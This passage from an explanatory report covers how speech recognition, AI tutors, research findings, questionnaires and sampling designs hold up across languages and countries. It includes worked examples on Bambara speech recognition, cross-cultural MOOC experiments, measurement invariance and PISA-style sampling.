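Accents also make speech recognition much less accurate, even in English. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 systems on English spoken with more than 100 African accents. OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 2% on a standard set of audiobook recordings and 26% on a general collection of African-accented speech. The best system on that collection, at 12%, was trained on African speech. Its maker, Intron Health, also ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful. The recordings include medical consultations and parliamentary debates but no lessons. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) used new recordings of six accents, including Indian, Filipino and Scottish, and still found substantial gaps between standard and accented English.

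Languages with little recorded speech are further behind. In Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali, the best system tested in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) got 47.5% of words wrong. A small local project can reduce such errors. For *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara*, Dembele, Diarra and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 children in and around Bamako reading school texts aloud and trained an existing Bambara system further on the recordings. Its error rate on other children's reading fell from 42% to 22%, and it ran on an ordinary smartphone without an internet connection.

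Most of the gain came from a small part of the data. Training on just the 1.6 hours of reading without repeats brought the error rate down to 23%. Adding another 45.6 hours, in which different children read the same texts, lowered it by one more percentage point, though a much smaller system did need the repeats. Researchers with a limited budget should probably record more texts before recording more readings of the same ones.

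Dembele and colleagues also had a coverage problem. Their readers were aged 9 to 18, mostly 13 to 17, and the error rate for children under 10 was still 29% after the extra training. Classroom trials went well, but every child in them was at least 10, and children usually learn to read before that age.

Even a low word error rate can mislead when the speakers are learners. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish lessons, explains that speech recognition may replace what a learner said with what the learner presumably meant. Suppose a child reads a 50-word passage and gets 5 words wrong. Software that writes out the correct passage has an error rate of only 10%, but it has missed every mistake. A test of a reading tutor should therefore also count how many of the children's mistakes appear in the transcript.

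### Content from somewhere else

A model can be fluent in a language and still teach with examples, concepts or units that don't suit its pupils. The World Bank article on African education gives the example of a lesson plan for rural Tanzania built around pizza instead of chapati. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026) describes a more serious case in Nepal, where AI tutors tested on the school curriculum kept using foreign concepts and units in their explanations. The paper calls this a "contextual blindspot" and recommends further training on Nepalese material. The test was not in Nepali, so it doesn't show how well the tutors would do in the language many pupils speak.

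Wealthy English-speaking countries have a similar problem. *Mainstream AI fails key Australia, NZ curriculum test* (Williams, 2026) reports on a benchmark of about 13,500 questions and answers. Seven leading models did well on broad questions about education but poorly on the details of the Australian and New Zealand curricula. The benchmark also covered a commercial product made for this purpose, so the results may also serve as advertising. But the weakness is easy to believe, since curricula are long, change every few years and are discussed on few websites.

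Language and local knowledge are separate problems. *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa*, an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a test in 16 African languages. Models did badly on questions about African culture even in English, which suggests that better translation won't be enough. EdTech Hub (2026), a research partnership on technology in schools, cites a Chilean test in which models easily identified Buenos Aires but failed to recognise common foods of the region.

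All such tests depend on someone's judgement of what counts as local. A curriculum gives a ministry a firmer basis for that judgement than culture does, because it already specifies what pupils should learn.

### A test that a ministry could run

Suppose an invented country wants a maths tutor for lower-secondary pupils, and the supplier reports excellent results in English. The ministry could run its own test in five steps:

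1. List what the tutor will have to do, such as explaining a method or finding the mistake in a pupil's work, and draw topics for each task from the national curriculum.
2. Ask local teachers to write the items in the language of instruction, using wrong answers that their own pupils have given. A second teacher, who is a native speaker, checks each one.
3. Translate the items into English, and run both versions on the exact product that schools would receive.
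4. Give the same items to a group of local teachers. Other teachers then rate all the open answers without knowing which came from the tutor.
5. Before anyone sees the results, decide what score the tutor must reach.

A language model can help draft test questions. Lelièvre and colleagues gave a model the curriculum, teachers' guides and pupils' books, and used experts only for the final review. The Kiswahili questions still needed two reviewers. After an expert on teaching had approved 138 of them, a native speaker rejected 3 and corrected 10, mostly because the answer key left out other correct answers.

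Finding qualified raters can be the hardest part of testing. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) notes that countries with small languages have few of them and few commercial tools. Such a country may need to spread the rating over several months.

The number of items matters because a short test can miss a large drop. Suppose the tutor answers 85% of items correctly in English, and the ministry wants to find out if it manages only 75% in the local language. With different items in each language, the usual formula is:

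items per language = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a drop of this size. So the ministry needs about 250 items in each language. With only 50, the margin of error on the difference would be about 16 points, so the test could easily miss a 10-point drop.

Using the same items in both languages, as in step 3, makes the test more efficient. For example, out of every 100 items, the tutor might get 72 right in both languages, 13 right only in English, 3 right only in the local language, and 12 wrong in both. Only the 16 items with different results contribute to the gap, and neither language is at a disadvantage because it happened to get harder items.

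| Drop to detect | Items | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 75% | Different in each language | About 250 per language |
| 85% to 75% | The same in both languages | About 125 |
| 85% to 80% | Different in each language | About 900 per language |

These numbers apply only if the items are independent. A model that gets one question about a diagram right or wrong tends to do the same on the others, so ten questions about one diagram count for fewer than ten independent items. The ministry also needs the full number of items for every grade or subject it wants to judge separately.

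The threshold should apply to the lower end of the margin of error. Suppose local teachers score 86% and the ministry will accept a tutor up to 10 points worse, so the threshold is 76%. If the tutor gets 205 of 250 items right, it scores 82%, with a 95% interval from about 77% to 87%, and it passes. If it gets 195 right, it scores 78%, but the interval starts at 73%, so the ministry should write more items or reject the tutor. The ministry should not approve the tutor merely because the gap with English was not statistically significant, since a very short test would nearly always give that result.

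To test an essay grader, the ministry uses real essays by local pupils. Two teachers mark each essay separately, and the ministry compares how much the grader differs from the teachers with how much the teachers differ from each other. It should do this for each home language and within each level of ability, because overall figures can hide differences between groups. Gayed's overall figures for German and Japanese speakers were almost the same.

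A tutor that passes the test above may still not help pupils learn. Devex's *Why AI can't transform classrooms until it learns local languages* describes pupils in Ghana learning fractions from Rori, a maths tutor that runs on WhatsApp, and EdTech Hub cites a study in which Rori improved their results. Only a trial in schools can show that a tutor improves results, but the test is a cheap way to decide which tutors are worth trying in schools.

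The ministry should keep most of its test items secret, as Fab AI does, because a model that has learned from the published answers will score too well. It should also rerun the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Gayed cites a 2024 study in which language models agreed less with human markers on the second of two test dates. A school might not know that its model has been updated.

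## How to tell whether a finding or a measure holds in another culture

School systems adopt research findings from other countries as well as AI models. A ministry might read, for example, that students who plan their studying are more likely to finish a course. The evidence for such a finding usually rests on a questionnaire, a test or a set of labels designed in one country. When the result changes in another country, either the learners differ or the instrument works differently there, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the figures alone.

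The marshmallow test, a well-known measure of children's self-control, is a good example. A child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get a second one. Learning and the Brain's *Marshmallows and Beyond* describes a study by Yanaoka that gave Japanese and American children this test and a version with a gift to open:

| Median waiting time | Japanese children | American children |
|---|---|---|
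| Marshmallow | 15 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Gift | 4.6 minutes | 14.5 minutes |

A researcher who tested children only with marshmallows would conclude that Japanese children have far more self-control than American children, while one who used only gifts would conclude the opposite. Habit probably explains this, since Japanese children are used to waiting before they eat and American children to waiting before they open presents. A dataset that recorded only one of these tasks as "self-control" would show a large national gap that depended on the choice of reward.

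### A planning exercise in online courses

René Kizilcec and Geoffrey Cohen of Stanford ran a well-known experiment on this question, described in Stanford News' *An 8-minute exercise helps some online learners overcome obstacles* (2017). About 18,000 people from more than 80 countries took part, in two of Stanford's open online courses. Some spent about eight minutes writing down two good things that would come from the course and two obstacles, and then made "if-then" plans for the obstacles, such as making coffee if they were too tired to study after work.

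Across all participants, the exercise had no substantial effect. But in individualist countries such as the United States, where people tend to put the individual before the group, it made learners 32% more likely to finish in the first experiment and 15% more likely in the second. In collectivist countries, such as China and India, it had no effect. Only about 10% of learners finish courses like these, so a 32% relative increase would raise the completion rate to about 13%.

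The if-then planning exercise helped most, with a 78% gain, when learners in individualist countries faced obstacles they could get around, such as work or family duties. It had no effect on practical obstacles, such as having no internet connection, and learners in collectivist countries reported harder obstacles overall. The difference between countries may be cultural, if the plans suit people who expect to control their own time. It may also have nothing to do with culture, if the plans simply don't help people who have no internet connection.

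Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020) then tried to repeat such results on a much larger scale in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*. They tested five short exercises over two and a half years in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford, randomly assigning 269,169 registered learners to the exercises and publishing their predictions in advance. None of the five significantly raised completion overall. The planning exercises made learners more active for the first few weeks, but the effect then faded. According to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020), the team had predicted that choosing someone to hold them accountable would help learners most in less individualist countries, but this prediction also failed.

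One result partly replicated. In an earlier experiment, which Stanford News (2017) also covered, a short exercise about learners' own values raised completion in less developed countries from 17% to 41%. In the large study, a similar exercise raised it by almost 3%, and only in courses where learners from poorer countries were finishing much less often than others. In some courses without that gap, the exercise lowered completion.

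Chance alone probably can't explain such a large fall. About 370 of the 2,286 learners in the earlier experiment's first course lived in less developed countries, or around 120 per group if the researchers split them evenly between two exercises and a control. Even with groups that small, the margin of error on a 24-point gain is about 11 points. The first courses may have suited the exercise unusually well, so a teacher would want to know which courses will have a gap, but Kizilcec and colleagues found that machine learning could hardly predict this.

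The 2017 result is still cited without the correction. *Enculturating the science of international development* (Thomas and Markus, 2023) describes planning exercises as a strategy that failed in India and China but worked "robustly" in the United States. However, planning exercises did not raise completion in Kizilcec's larger study, and *Facilitating goal setting and planning to enhance online self-regulation of learning* (2021) found no significant benefit from the same kind of exercise in five online courses. The 2021 paper suggests that the exercise's effect may depend on how long a goal takes to reach, a factor unrelated to nationality.

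### When a difference between countries is not one

A newer experiment shows how hard it is to establish a national difference. Li, Kizilcec and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Accountability Interventions on Environmental Educators' Engagement in MOOCs*, started from the observation that Indian learners were more inclined than Americans to involve other people in monitoring their progress. They ran an online course for environmental educators with 1,259 participants, 29% from China and 27% from the United States. They encouraged one group to discuss their progress with someone in the course and another with someone outside it, and gave a third group no such encouragement.

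Neither prompt changed the average number of discussion posts or the share of people who completed the final project. With all countries combined, people encouraged to find a partner inside the course wrote fewer comments. Among Americans, those with a partner outside the course posted more and completed more projects than those with one inside.

It would be easy to read this as a specifically American response, but a significant result in one country and a non-significant one in another do not show that the countries differ. Here are invented figures for an exercise tested in two countries:

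| | Gain in completion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 points | 1 to 15 |
| Country B | 4 points | −3 to 11 |
| Difference between A and B | 4 points | −6 to 14 |

The gain is significant in A and not in B, but the data are compatible with the same gain in both. An analyst has to test the difference between the two gains, which takes many more learners. In the environmental course, each group had only about 115 Americans and 120 Chinese, so even a comparison within one country could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more in project completion.

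Li, Kizilcec and colleagues also review other exercises that seem to work differently by country. A message about what learners ought to do raised completion among Americans but not among Chinese learners. Discussion activities were associated with better progress in English-speaking Western countries and slower progress in South Asia. These findings make national differences more plausible in general, but each finding needs the same check.

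### Asking for help in three countries

Tutoring software records what pupils do, so researchers don't have to ask them. In *Towards Understanding How to Assess Help-Seeking Behavior Across Cultures*, Ogan, Walker and colleagues (2014) gave the same American program for teaching scatterplots to 139 pupils in the United States, 127 in the Philippines and 85 in Costa Rica. The pupils, aged 12 to 14, used it for 80 minutes and took a test before and after. The researchers extracted 17 habits from the logs, such as asking for a hint on an unfamiliar skill or pausing for a long time after reading a hint. For each country, they built a model that used these habits to predict how much a pupil's score rose.

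The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual learning, where 0 means the model is useless and 1 means it is perfect. The figures for a model in its own country come from pupils who were not in its training data.

| Model trained in | Tested in Costa Rica | Tested in the Philippines | Tested in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Philippines | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
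| United States | −0.09 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The American model predicted learning in the Philippines better than the Philippine model did, but it failed in Costa Rica. Even a model trained on pupils from all three countries failed there (−0.07). Pupils who avoided asking for help on skills they barely knew learned more in the United States and the Philippines but less in Costa Rica.

The evidence that the models transfer is weaker than Ogan and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the models transfer more often than expected by chance because 10 of 12 correlations were positive. But three of the 12 come from testing a model on its own country, and three from the combined model, which was trained on data from every country. Five of the six real transfers were positive, which happens fairly often by luck. With so few pupils, a correlation has to reach about 0.17 to 0.21 to be distinguishable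 from zero, and only the American model tested in the Philippines reached that level.

Differences in how much pupils work together may plausibly explain the failure in Costa Rica. In earlier studies, Costa Rican pupils often left their own computers to solve a problem together, then went back to type in the answer. Pupils in Mexico and Brazil also worked together much more than Americans did. In American classes with this software, pupils spent only 4% of their time talking to classmates or the teacher, so the program was their main source of help. Pupils who pause for a long time after a hint may therefore be thinking silently in one country and talking to classmates in another.

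Some patterns held more widely. Pupils at all three sites learned from the program. A detector of careless mistakes built on American data worked in the Philippines, and one built on Philippine data worked in the United States. Clicking through hints to get the answer was associated with less learning in both countries, although it was defined as answering within 1 second of a hint in the Philippine model and within 19.5 seconds in the American one.

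Other habits differed even between these two countries. American pupils went off-task much more often, while Filipino pupils more often "gamed the system", getting through the exercises by exploiting hints or guessing. The program's animated character, which looked angry at pupils who did this, reduced gaming in the United States but not in the Philippines.

### Is it culture?

Two countries can differ in wealth, curriculum, class size and many other things besides culture. *Self-Regulation and Mathematics Performance in German and Iranian Students* lists possible reasons for its results besides culture, including grading systems, teachers' expectations and the different payment that some of the German students received. In the environmental course, people in China used a separate website for the course materials, so a difference between Chinese and American participants could come from the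 website.

Ogan and colleagues tried to choose comparable schools. At each site, the pupils belonged to the local ethnic majority and attended a state school that was neither rich nor poor by local standards. But they studied only one site per country. The American site was in a town of 17,000 people, the Costa Rican one in a town of 10,000 and the Philippine one in a city of 2.8 million. An apparent Costa Rican pattern could therefore be specific to one town or even one teacher.

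Ogan and colleagues could at least test one rival explanation, that pupils who already knew more used the program differently. American pupils started with an average score of 63%, compared with 33% in Costa Rica and 18% in the Philippines. When the researchers made the first test score available to the models as an extra predictor, it was not needed in any of them. The American and Philippine models were the most similar, although those countries had the most different starting scores, which is the opposite of what this explanation implies.

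The similarity between the United States and the Philippines isn't strong evidence of a universal pattern. The United States set up the Philippine public school system when it ruled the islands, and Philippine schools still teach mathematics largely in English. Classrooms in the two countries may be similar because of this shared history.

The most convincing way to show that culture matters is to measure the habit thought to cause the difference, rather than using country as a proxy for it. If collaboration explains the Costa Rican result, pupils who work alone should get similar results in Costa Rica and the United States, as should pupils who work in pairs. Data from several schools per country would allow that comparison and would also capture differences within each country. For example, people in India who enrol in a Stanford course in English may have more in common with Californian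 students than with most Indians.

Justin Reich of MIT, who worked on the large study of online courses, thinks researchers who find something that works should ask what they would need to change for it to work elsewhere (Young, 2020, *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*). In June 2026, a workshop in Seoul still listed among its open questions whether technology designed in one culture can stay effective in others (CATS2026, 2026, *8th International Workshop on Culturally-Aware Tutoring Systems*).

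### Translating a questionnaire

Before interpreting a gap between countries, a researcher should check the instrument, starting with the translation. Many teams translate a questionnaire, ask somebody else to translate it back, and compare the result with the original. This catches gross errors, but it rewards clumsy word-for-word translations, because these are the easiest to turn back into the original. A better procedure has four steps:

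1. Two translators work independently, so that each one's choices expose doubtful choices by the other.
2. A third person, who knows the subject, compares the versions and settles the differences with both translators.
3. Interviewers try the questions on a few pupils, asking them to say in their own words what each question means and how they chose an answer.
4. The team corrects the questions and tries them on a larger group before the main survey.

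The PISA survey uses a version of the first two steps. The trial interviews matter just as much, because a correct translation can still mean something else to pupils. When asked about "a quiet place to study", pupils may think of a bedroom in one country and a public library in another.

Even a few of these interviews can reveal common misunderstandings. If 20% of pupils misunderstand a question, the chance that at least one of ten interviews will show it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If only 5% misunderstand it, the chance falls to 40%, so the larger trial is needed to find less common misunderstandings.

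### Measurement invariance

Even a well-translated questionnaire may not allow comparisons between countries. It has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in each of them. Statisticians test this with a factor model, which treats each answer as the product of a hidden trait, such as enjoyment of science:

answer = τ + λ × trait + error

The loading, λ, is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one point. The intercept, τ, is the answer that the model expects from somebody whose trait is zero. The error covers everything else that affects the answer. The test has three steps, and each allows a further kind of comparison:

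| Step | What has to be the same in both countries | What a researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Which questions belong to which trait | Whether the trait exists in the same form |
| Loadings | How strongly each question responds to the trait | Relationships, such as whether enjoyment goes with higher marks |
| Intercepts | What people with the same level of the trait answer | The countries' averages |

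In an invented example, pupils in countries A and B enjoy science equally, with an average of 5 on a hidden scale from 0 to 10. They answer four questions on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

| Question | Loading in both countries | Intercept in A | Intercept in B | Average answer in A | Average answer in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy learning science | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
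| I look forward to science lessons | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| I ask my teacher questions about science | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| I like reading about science | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average of the four | | | | 3.0 | 2.8 |

In country B, pupils rarely question a teacher, however much they like the subject. This lowers the third question's intercept there and creates a gap of 0.2 in the average score. With an average loading of 0.4, a reader would mistake this for a difference of 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 points in enjoyment, although enjoyment is the same in both countries. The usual remedy is to give the third question its own intercept in each country and compare enjoyment using the other three.

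Different loadings can also make enjoyment seem to matter less for marks in B than in A, even if it matters equally in both. If a question's loading is 0.4 in A and 0.1 in B, answers in B contain less information about enjoyment and more noise. This could partly explain why, in the PISA data, enjoyment of science was a weaker sign of high achievement in less developed countries.

To run the test, an analyst fits the model with every value free to differ between countries, then forces the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts as well, and checks how much worse the model fits at each step. In large surveys, even tiny differences are almost always statistically significant, so analysts usually rely on rules of thumb for how much loss of fit to accept.

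A questionnaire can pass all three steps and still mislead. Suppose pupils in country B tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, which raises their four answers by 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. These increases equal the loadings, so a real rise of one point in enjoyment would produce the same answers, and no test on these four questions could distinguish it from the tendency to agree. Adding a question worded the other way, such as "Science bores me", would help, because greater enjoyment would lower pupils' agreement with it, while a tendency to agree would raise it.

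Tests with right and wrong answers need a similar check, for differential item functioning. An analyst takes pupils with the same total score in both countries and compares how often they answer a particular question correctly. For example, among pupils who got 20 of 30 questions right, 70% in A and 45% in B might have answered a question about baseball averages correctly. The odds of a right answer are then 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 in A and 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82 in B, nearly three times as high in A.

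This only flags the question for a closer look. If pupils in B don't know the rules of baseball, the question is unfair as a test of mathematics and the analyst should drop it. If schools in B teach averages a year later, the question measures a real difference in what pupils know, and dropping it would hide that difference. Teachers from both countries have to decide which it is. The check is also of little use when most of the questions favour the same country, because the total score is then unfair too.

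### Who assigns the labels

Programs that detect boredom, engagement or good teaching learn from labels that people assign while watching classes or videos. An American observer might mark two whispering pupils as off-task, while a Costa Rican observer might think they are helping each other. The program will learn whichever judgment is in the labels and apply it to every pupil.

Ideas of good teaching also vary. Some pupils feel embarrassed when a teacher discusses their mistake in front of the class, while others see a chance to improve, and teachers in different countries handle mistakes differently. A rating scheme that awards points for discussing mistakes openly may therefore give lower scores to teachers who correct pupils in private to spare their feelings.

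Researchers usually report how well observers agree with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck. Suppose that two foreign observers and one local observer each label the same 100 pupils as engaged or not:

| | Two foreign observers | A foreign and a local observer |
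|---|---|---|
| Both say "engaged" | 55 | 58 |
| Both say "not engaged" | 35 | 18 |
| They disagree | 10 | 24 |
| Agreement by chance | 52% | 56% |
| Kappa | 0.79 | 0.45 |

The foreign observers would publish their kappa of 0.79, which most researchers consider good, but it shows only that they share the same idea of engagement. That idea may be wrong for these pupils. The foreign observer calls 60 pupils engaged and the local one 80, and in 22 of their 24 disagreements only the local observer says "engaged". This suggests that the two observers define engagement differently, since careless mistakes would fall more evenly on both sides.

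A project that labels pupils in several countries should have local and foreign observers label some of the same material, and report agreement within each group and between them. Agreement measures such as kappa can't show who is right. Local observers may have prejudices too, for example about pupils from a poorer region. The project can ask the pupils what they were doing, or check whose labels better predict what the pupils learned.

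### Categories that do not match

To test whether a finding holds for different groups, researchers also need to classify learners, and the categories differ between countries. American racial categories mean little in India, where official records use caste and tribe. Brazil's census asks about colour or race and includes a large mixed category. Definitions of "rural" also vary. Denmark counts a settlement of 200 people as urban, while many countries require several thousand.

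Measures of wealth can also mean different things in different countries. The pupils Ogan and colleagues studied all came from ordinary families by local standards, but annual output per person was about 15 times as high in the American town ($41,500) as in the Philippine city ($2,760). A relative measure is better for studying status within a society, and an absolute one for questions such as whether a family can afford a computer. A dataset that covers several countries should contain both.

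The law also limits which categories researchers can record. France generally forbids the collection of data on race or ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions, and the European Union's data-protection law allows it only under conditions such as explicit consent. Researchers there may be able to record the language a family speaks at home, the region or the parents' education. These often relate more directly to learning, but researchers can't use them to tell whether a model is unfair to an ethnic minority whose members speak the majority's language and live in the same towns.

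A practical solution is to record each learner's background in two ways. One uses local categories, in the words people there use for themselves, as in the American study that asked pupils to complete the sentence "I am". The other uses a short list of items that mean nearly the same everywhere, such as years of parental schooling or whether the home language is the language of instruction. The dataset's makers should publish the rules that connect the two, so that anyone who disagrees with their grouping can redo it. If they keep only the common list, later researchers cannot recover the local categories.

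## How to design a sample that covers several countries

A team that collects new data can avoid many of the problems described so far by deciding whom to include before it recruits anyone. In the standard survey procedure, the team first writes down the target population and the decision the data will inform. It then chooses the important characteristics on which places differ and uses them to sort schools into groups called strata. Finally, it draws schools at random from each stratum and learners from each school, with extra learners from groups that would otherwise be too small to study.

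Suppose three neighbouring countries want to build a shared model that predicts which lower-secondary pupils will leave school within a year, so that counsellors can visit them.

### The target and the decision

A good description of the target population lets anyone tell whether a particular child belongs to it. For the three countries, it could be "all pupils enrolled in grades 7 to 9, in any state or private school, on 1 October 2028". "Young people in the region" would be too vague, because it doesn't settle whether a girl who left school in grade 5 counts. The first description excludes her, and the ministries should say so openly, because a model built on these data can't help children who leave school before grade 7.

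The decision the data will inform determines what to collect. Counsellors will act on predictions about individual pupils, so the data must include each pupil's outcome a year later and enough pupils from every group that matters who left school. If the ministries only wanted to compare average attendance, a single visit to each school and a much smaller sample would do.

### Choosing the strata

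The most useful characteristics for strata are those that could change what a predictor means. In a town, frequent absence may be a sign that a pupil will drop out, while in a farming district it may only mean that the pupil is helping with the harvest and will come back. The language of instruction and whether the school continues after grade 9 could matter in a similar way. Characteristics that change only the mix of pupils are less urgent, because an analyst can correct for them later with weights.

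The list of schools also has to include the characteristic before the team draws the sample. Few lists show what language pupils speak at home, so the team usually has to use the region or the language of instruction instead.

Each characteristic used to stratify a sample multiplies the number of strata. Four regions, two types of location (urban and rural), two types of school (state and private) and two languages of instruction make 32 strata. A sample of 150 schools would put fewer than five in each on average, and the team needs at least two per stratum to estimate its margin of error. One more yes-or-no characteristic would double the number of strata, so it is better to merge strata that are unlikely to differ from each other.

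Countries don't have to use the same strata, and the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* has a separate list of variables for each country.

### How PISA draws its sample

The OECD's PISA survey is the best-documented example of a sample that covers many countries. *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026) reports that more than 760,000 students from 91 countries and economies took part in the 2025 round, representing about 33 million fifteen-year-olds.

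The design has two stages. In each country, a contractor first draws schools, and a school's chance of selection is proportional to its number of fifteen-year-olds. The country's own PISA office then draws about 42 students from a complete list of each school's fifteen-year-olds. Large schools are likelier to enter the sample, but each of their students is less likely to be picked once they do, and the two effects cancel out. Here is how that works in an invented country with 63,000 fifteen-year-olds and a sample of 150 schools:

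| | School with 210 fifteen-year-olds | School with 84 fifteen-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the school is drawn | 150 × 210 / 63,000 = 50% | 150 × 84 / 63,000 = 20% |
| Chance that a student is drawn, if the school is | 42 / 210 = 20% | 42 / 84 = 50% |
| Chance for each student overall | 10% | 10% |

The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* (2025) also make it difficult for a ministry to pick its best schools. The contractor normally draws the schools, and software draws the students. A country that prefers to do either itself has to hand over the data for checking. The main requirements for a country that takes the computer-based test are:

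| | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Schools | At least 150 |
| Students tested | At least 6,300 |
| Students per school | At least 25, or all of them in smaller schools |
| Students excluded | At most 5% of the target population |
| Schools that take part | At least 85% of those drawn (replacements can make up a shortfall) |
| Students who take part | At least 80% of those drawn in these schools |

A country with fewer than 6,300 eligible students tests all of them. A country could barely meet all three limits on exclusions and refusals and still have results for only about 65% of the learners it set out to cover (0.95 × 0.85 × 0.80), and the learners it missed would probably differ from the rest.

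Catalonia's results show why the limit on exclusions matters. *PISA Report*, from the Catalan newspaper Ara, says that 591 of the 2,545 students selected there in 2025 (23.2%) did not take the test. Schools or officials had excluded 493 of them for a cognitive, emotional or behavioural disability, 92 for insufficient command of the language and 6 for a physical disability. The region's education department told Catalan News that a "technical incident" meant the results could not be compared with those of other places or earlier years.

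Under the coverage formula from the first section, if the excluded students would have scored 80 points lower than the others, excluding 23.2% of students would raise the average by about 19 points, compared with 4 points at the 5% limit. The OECD treats about 20 points as roughly a year of schooling. Ara reports that several countries also exceeded the limit in the previous round, though by much less, including the Netherlands (8.4%), Latvia (7.9%) and Sweden (7.4%).

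In the 2025 results, the OECD marks Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States with an asterisk because each missed at least one sampling standard. So even the United States, which supplies the most open educational datasets, can have trouble drawing a proper sample of its own students.

### What PISA leaves out

PISA's target population is students aged 15 years and 3 months to 16 years and 2 months in grade 7 or above. It leaves out young people who have left school and those still in grade 6 after repeating years. This can distort comparisons over time as well as between countries. In Costa Rica, PISA scores in reading and mathematics appeared to fall, and OECD's *Fifteen-year-old students in Costa Rica and the context in which they learn* links this to more fifteen-year-olds from marginalised groups entering school. Scores did not fall among the more advantaged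 students, who would have been in school anyway. Average scores may therefore fall when a dataset starts to include learners it used to miss, even though the dataset has become more representative.

India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh did not take part in PISA 2025, and China, Ukraine, Iraq and Tajikistan took part only through certain regions or cities. PISA represents 33 million students, about a quarter of the world's fifteen-year-olds.

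PISA also can't show how learners change, since it tests different students in each round and gives each of them a two-hour test and a questionnaire only once. The three ministries could copy how PISA samples schools and students, but they would have to follow the students for a year and find out what happened to those who disappeared from the register. PISA's design may also change, as the OECD has been considering new sampling methods for its *First Draft PISA 2029 Technical Standards* (2026).

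### Why the number of schools matters most

Because schoolmates share teachers, a neighbourhood and often a social class, a sample loses information through the design effect mentioned in the first section:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of learners per school, and ρ (rho) is the similarity of schoolmates, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the total number of learners sampled by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independently drawn learners that would give as much information.

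For PISA's 150 schools of 42 learners, with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 41 × 0.3 = 13.3. The 6,300 learners are therefore worth about 474 independent ones. This value of ρ is realistic. On average across OECD countries, 31% of the variation in science scores in 2025 was between schools. The share was below 10% in Iceland, Finland and Norway, and at least 50% in ten countries, including Kenya, Germany and the Netherlands. The effective sample size depends heavily on it:

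| Sample | Learners | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 schools, 42 learners each | 6,300 | 1,235 | 474 | 293 |
| 150 schools, 10 learners each | 1,500 | 789 | 405 | 273 |
| 10 schools, 630 learners each | 6,300 | 99 | 33 | 20 |

With ρ = 0.3, a team that tested 10 learners per school instead of 42, in the same number of schools, would cut testing by three quarters and lose only 15% of the information. If it tested 6,300 learners from just ten schools, it would get only as much information as a simple random sample of 33 learners would provide. On a scale with a standard deviation of 100, the margin of error with ten schools would be about 34 points, compared with 9 points for PISA's design.

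However many learners a team tests in each school, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of schools divided by ρ, which is 500 for 150 schools with ρ = 0.3. The same applies to countries if a team wants them to represent a larger group. Suppose a fifth of the variation among learners in low- and middle-income countries lies between countries. Then data from three of these countries, even if drawn at random, give an effective sample size of at most 3 / 0.2 = 15 learners for estimating the average of the whole group. Our three ministries avoid this problem because they only want to draw conclusions about their own countries.

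Good strata recover some of the precision lost by sampling learners in clusters. If the strata account for half of the differences between schools, the 6,300 learners give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 900, because the sample contains the right number of each kind of school and chance affects only the remaining differences. This helps most in countries that sort pupils into academic and vocational schools, where the type of school accounts for much of the difference between schools.

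These figures all apply to estimating an average. When a study compares boys and girls in the same schools, most of what schoolmates share cancels out, so additional learners in each school are more useful. A model also learns from differences between classmates, so a large dataset from ten schools can still be good training data for those schools and others like them. But it can't show how much the relationships the model learns vary from one school to another.

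The best number of learners per school also depends on cost. The usual formula is:

m = √((cost per school / cost per learner) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

If a visit costs $600 and each learner adds $10, with ρ = 0.3, the formula gives √(60 × 0.7 / 0.3), or about 12 learners per school. With a budget of $90,000, the team could test 12 learners in each of 125 schools, and the sample would be as precise as one of 349 independent learners. If it tested 42 per school, it could afford only 88 schools, and the sample would be as precise as one of 278. PISA has reasons to test more learners per school than the formula suggests. For example, no student answers every question, and the OECD sets its minimum of 25 per school so that the students in each school together cover a good range of the test.

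### How large each group has to be

The OECD uses fixed minimums to ensure that a group is large enough to study separately, such as 50 schools and 2,100 students for a region that wants its own results. For testing a model, it is better to choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest performance gap that would change the decision.

Suppose the three ministries expect the model to catch 80% of the urban pupils who leave school, and would not use it if it caught only 70% of the rural ones. The formula is the one from the test of language models:

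leavers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

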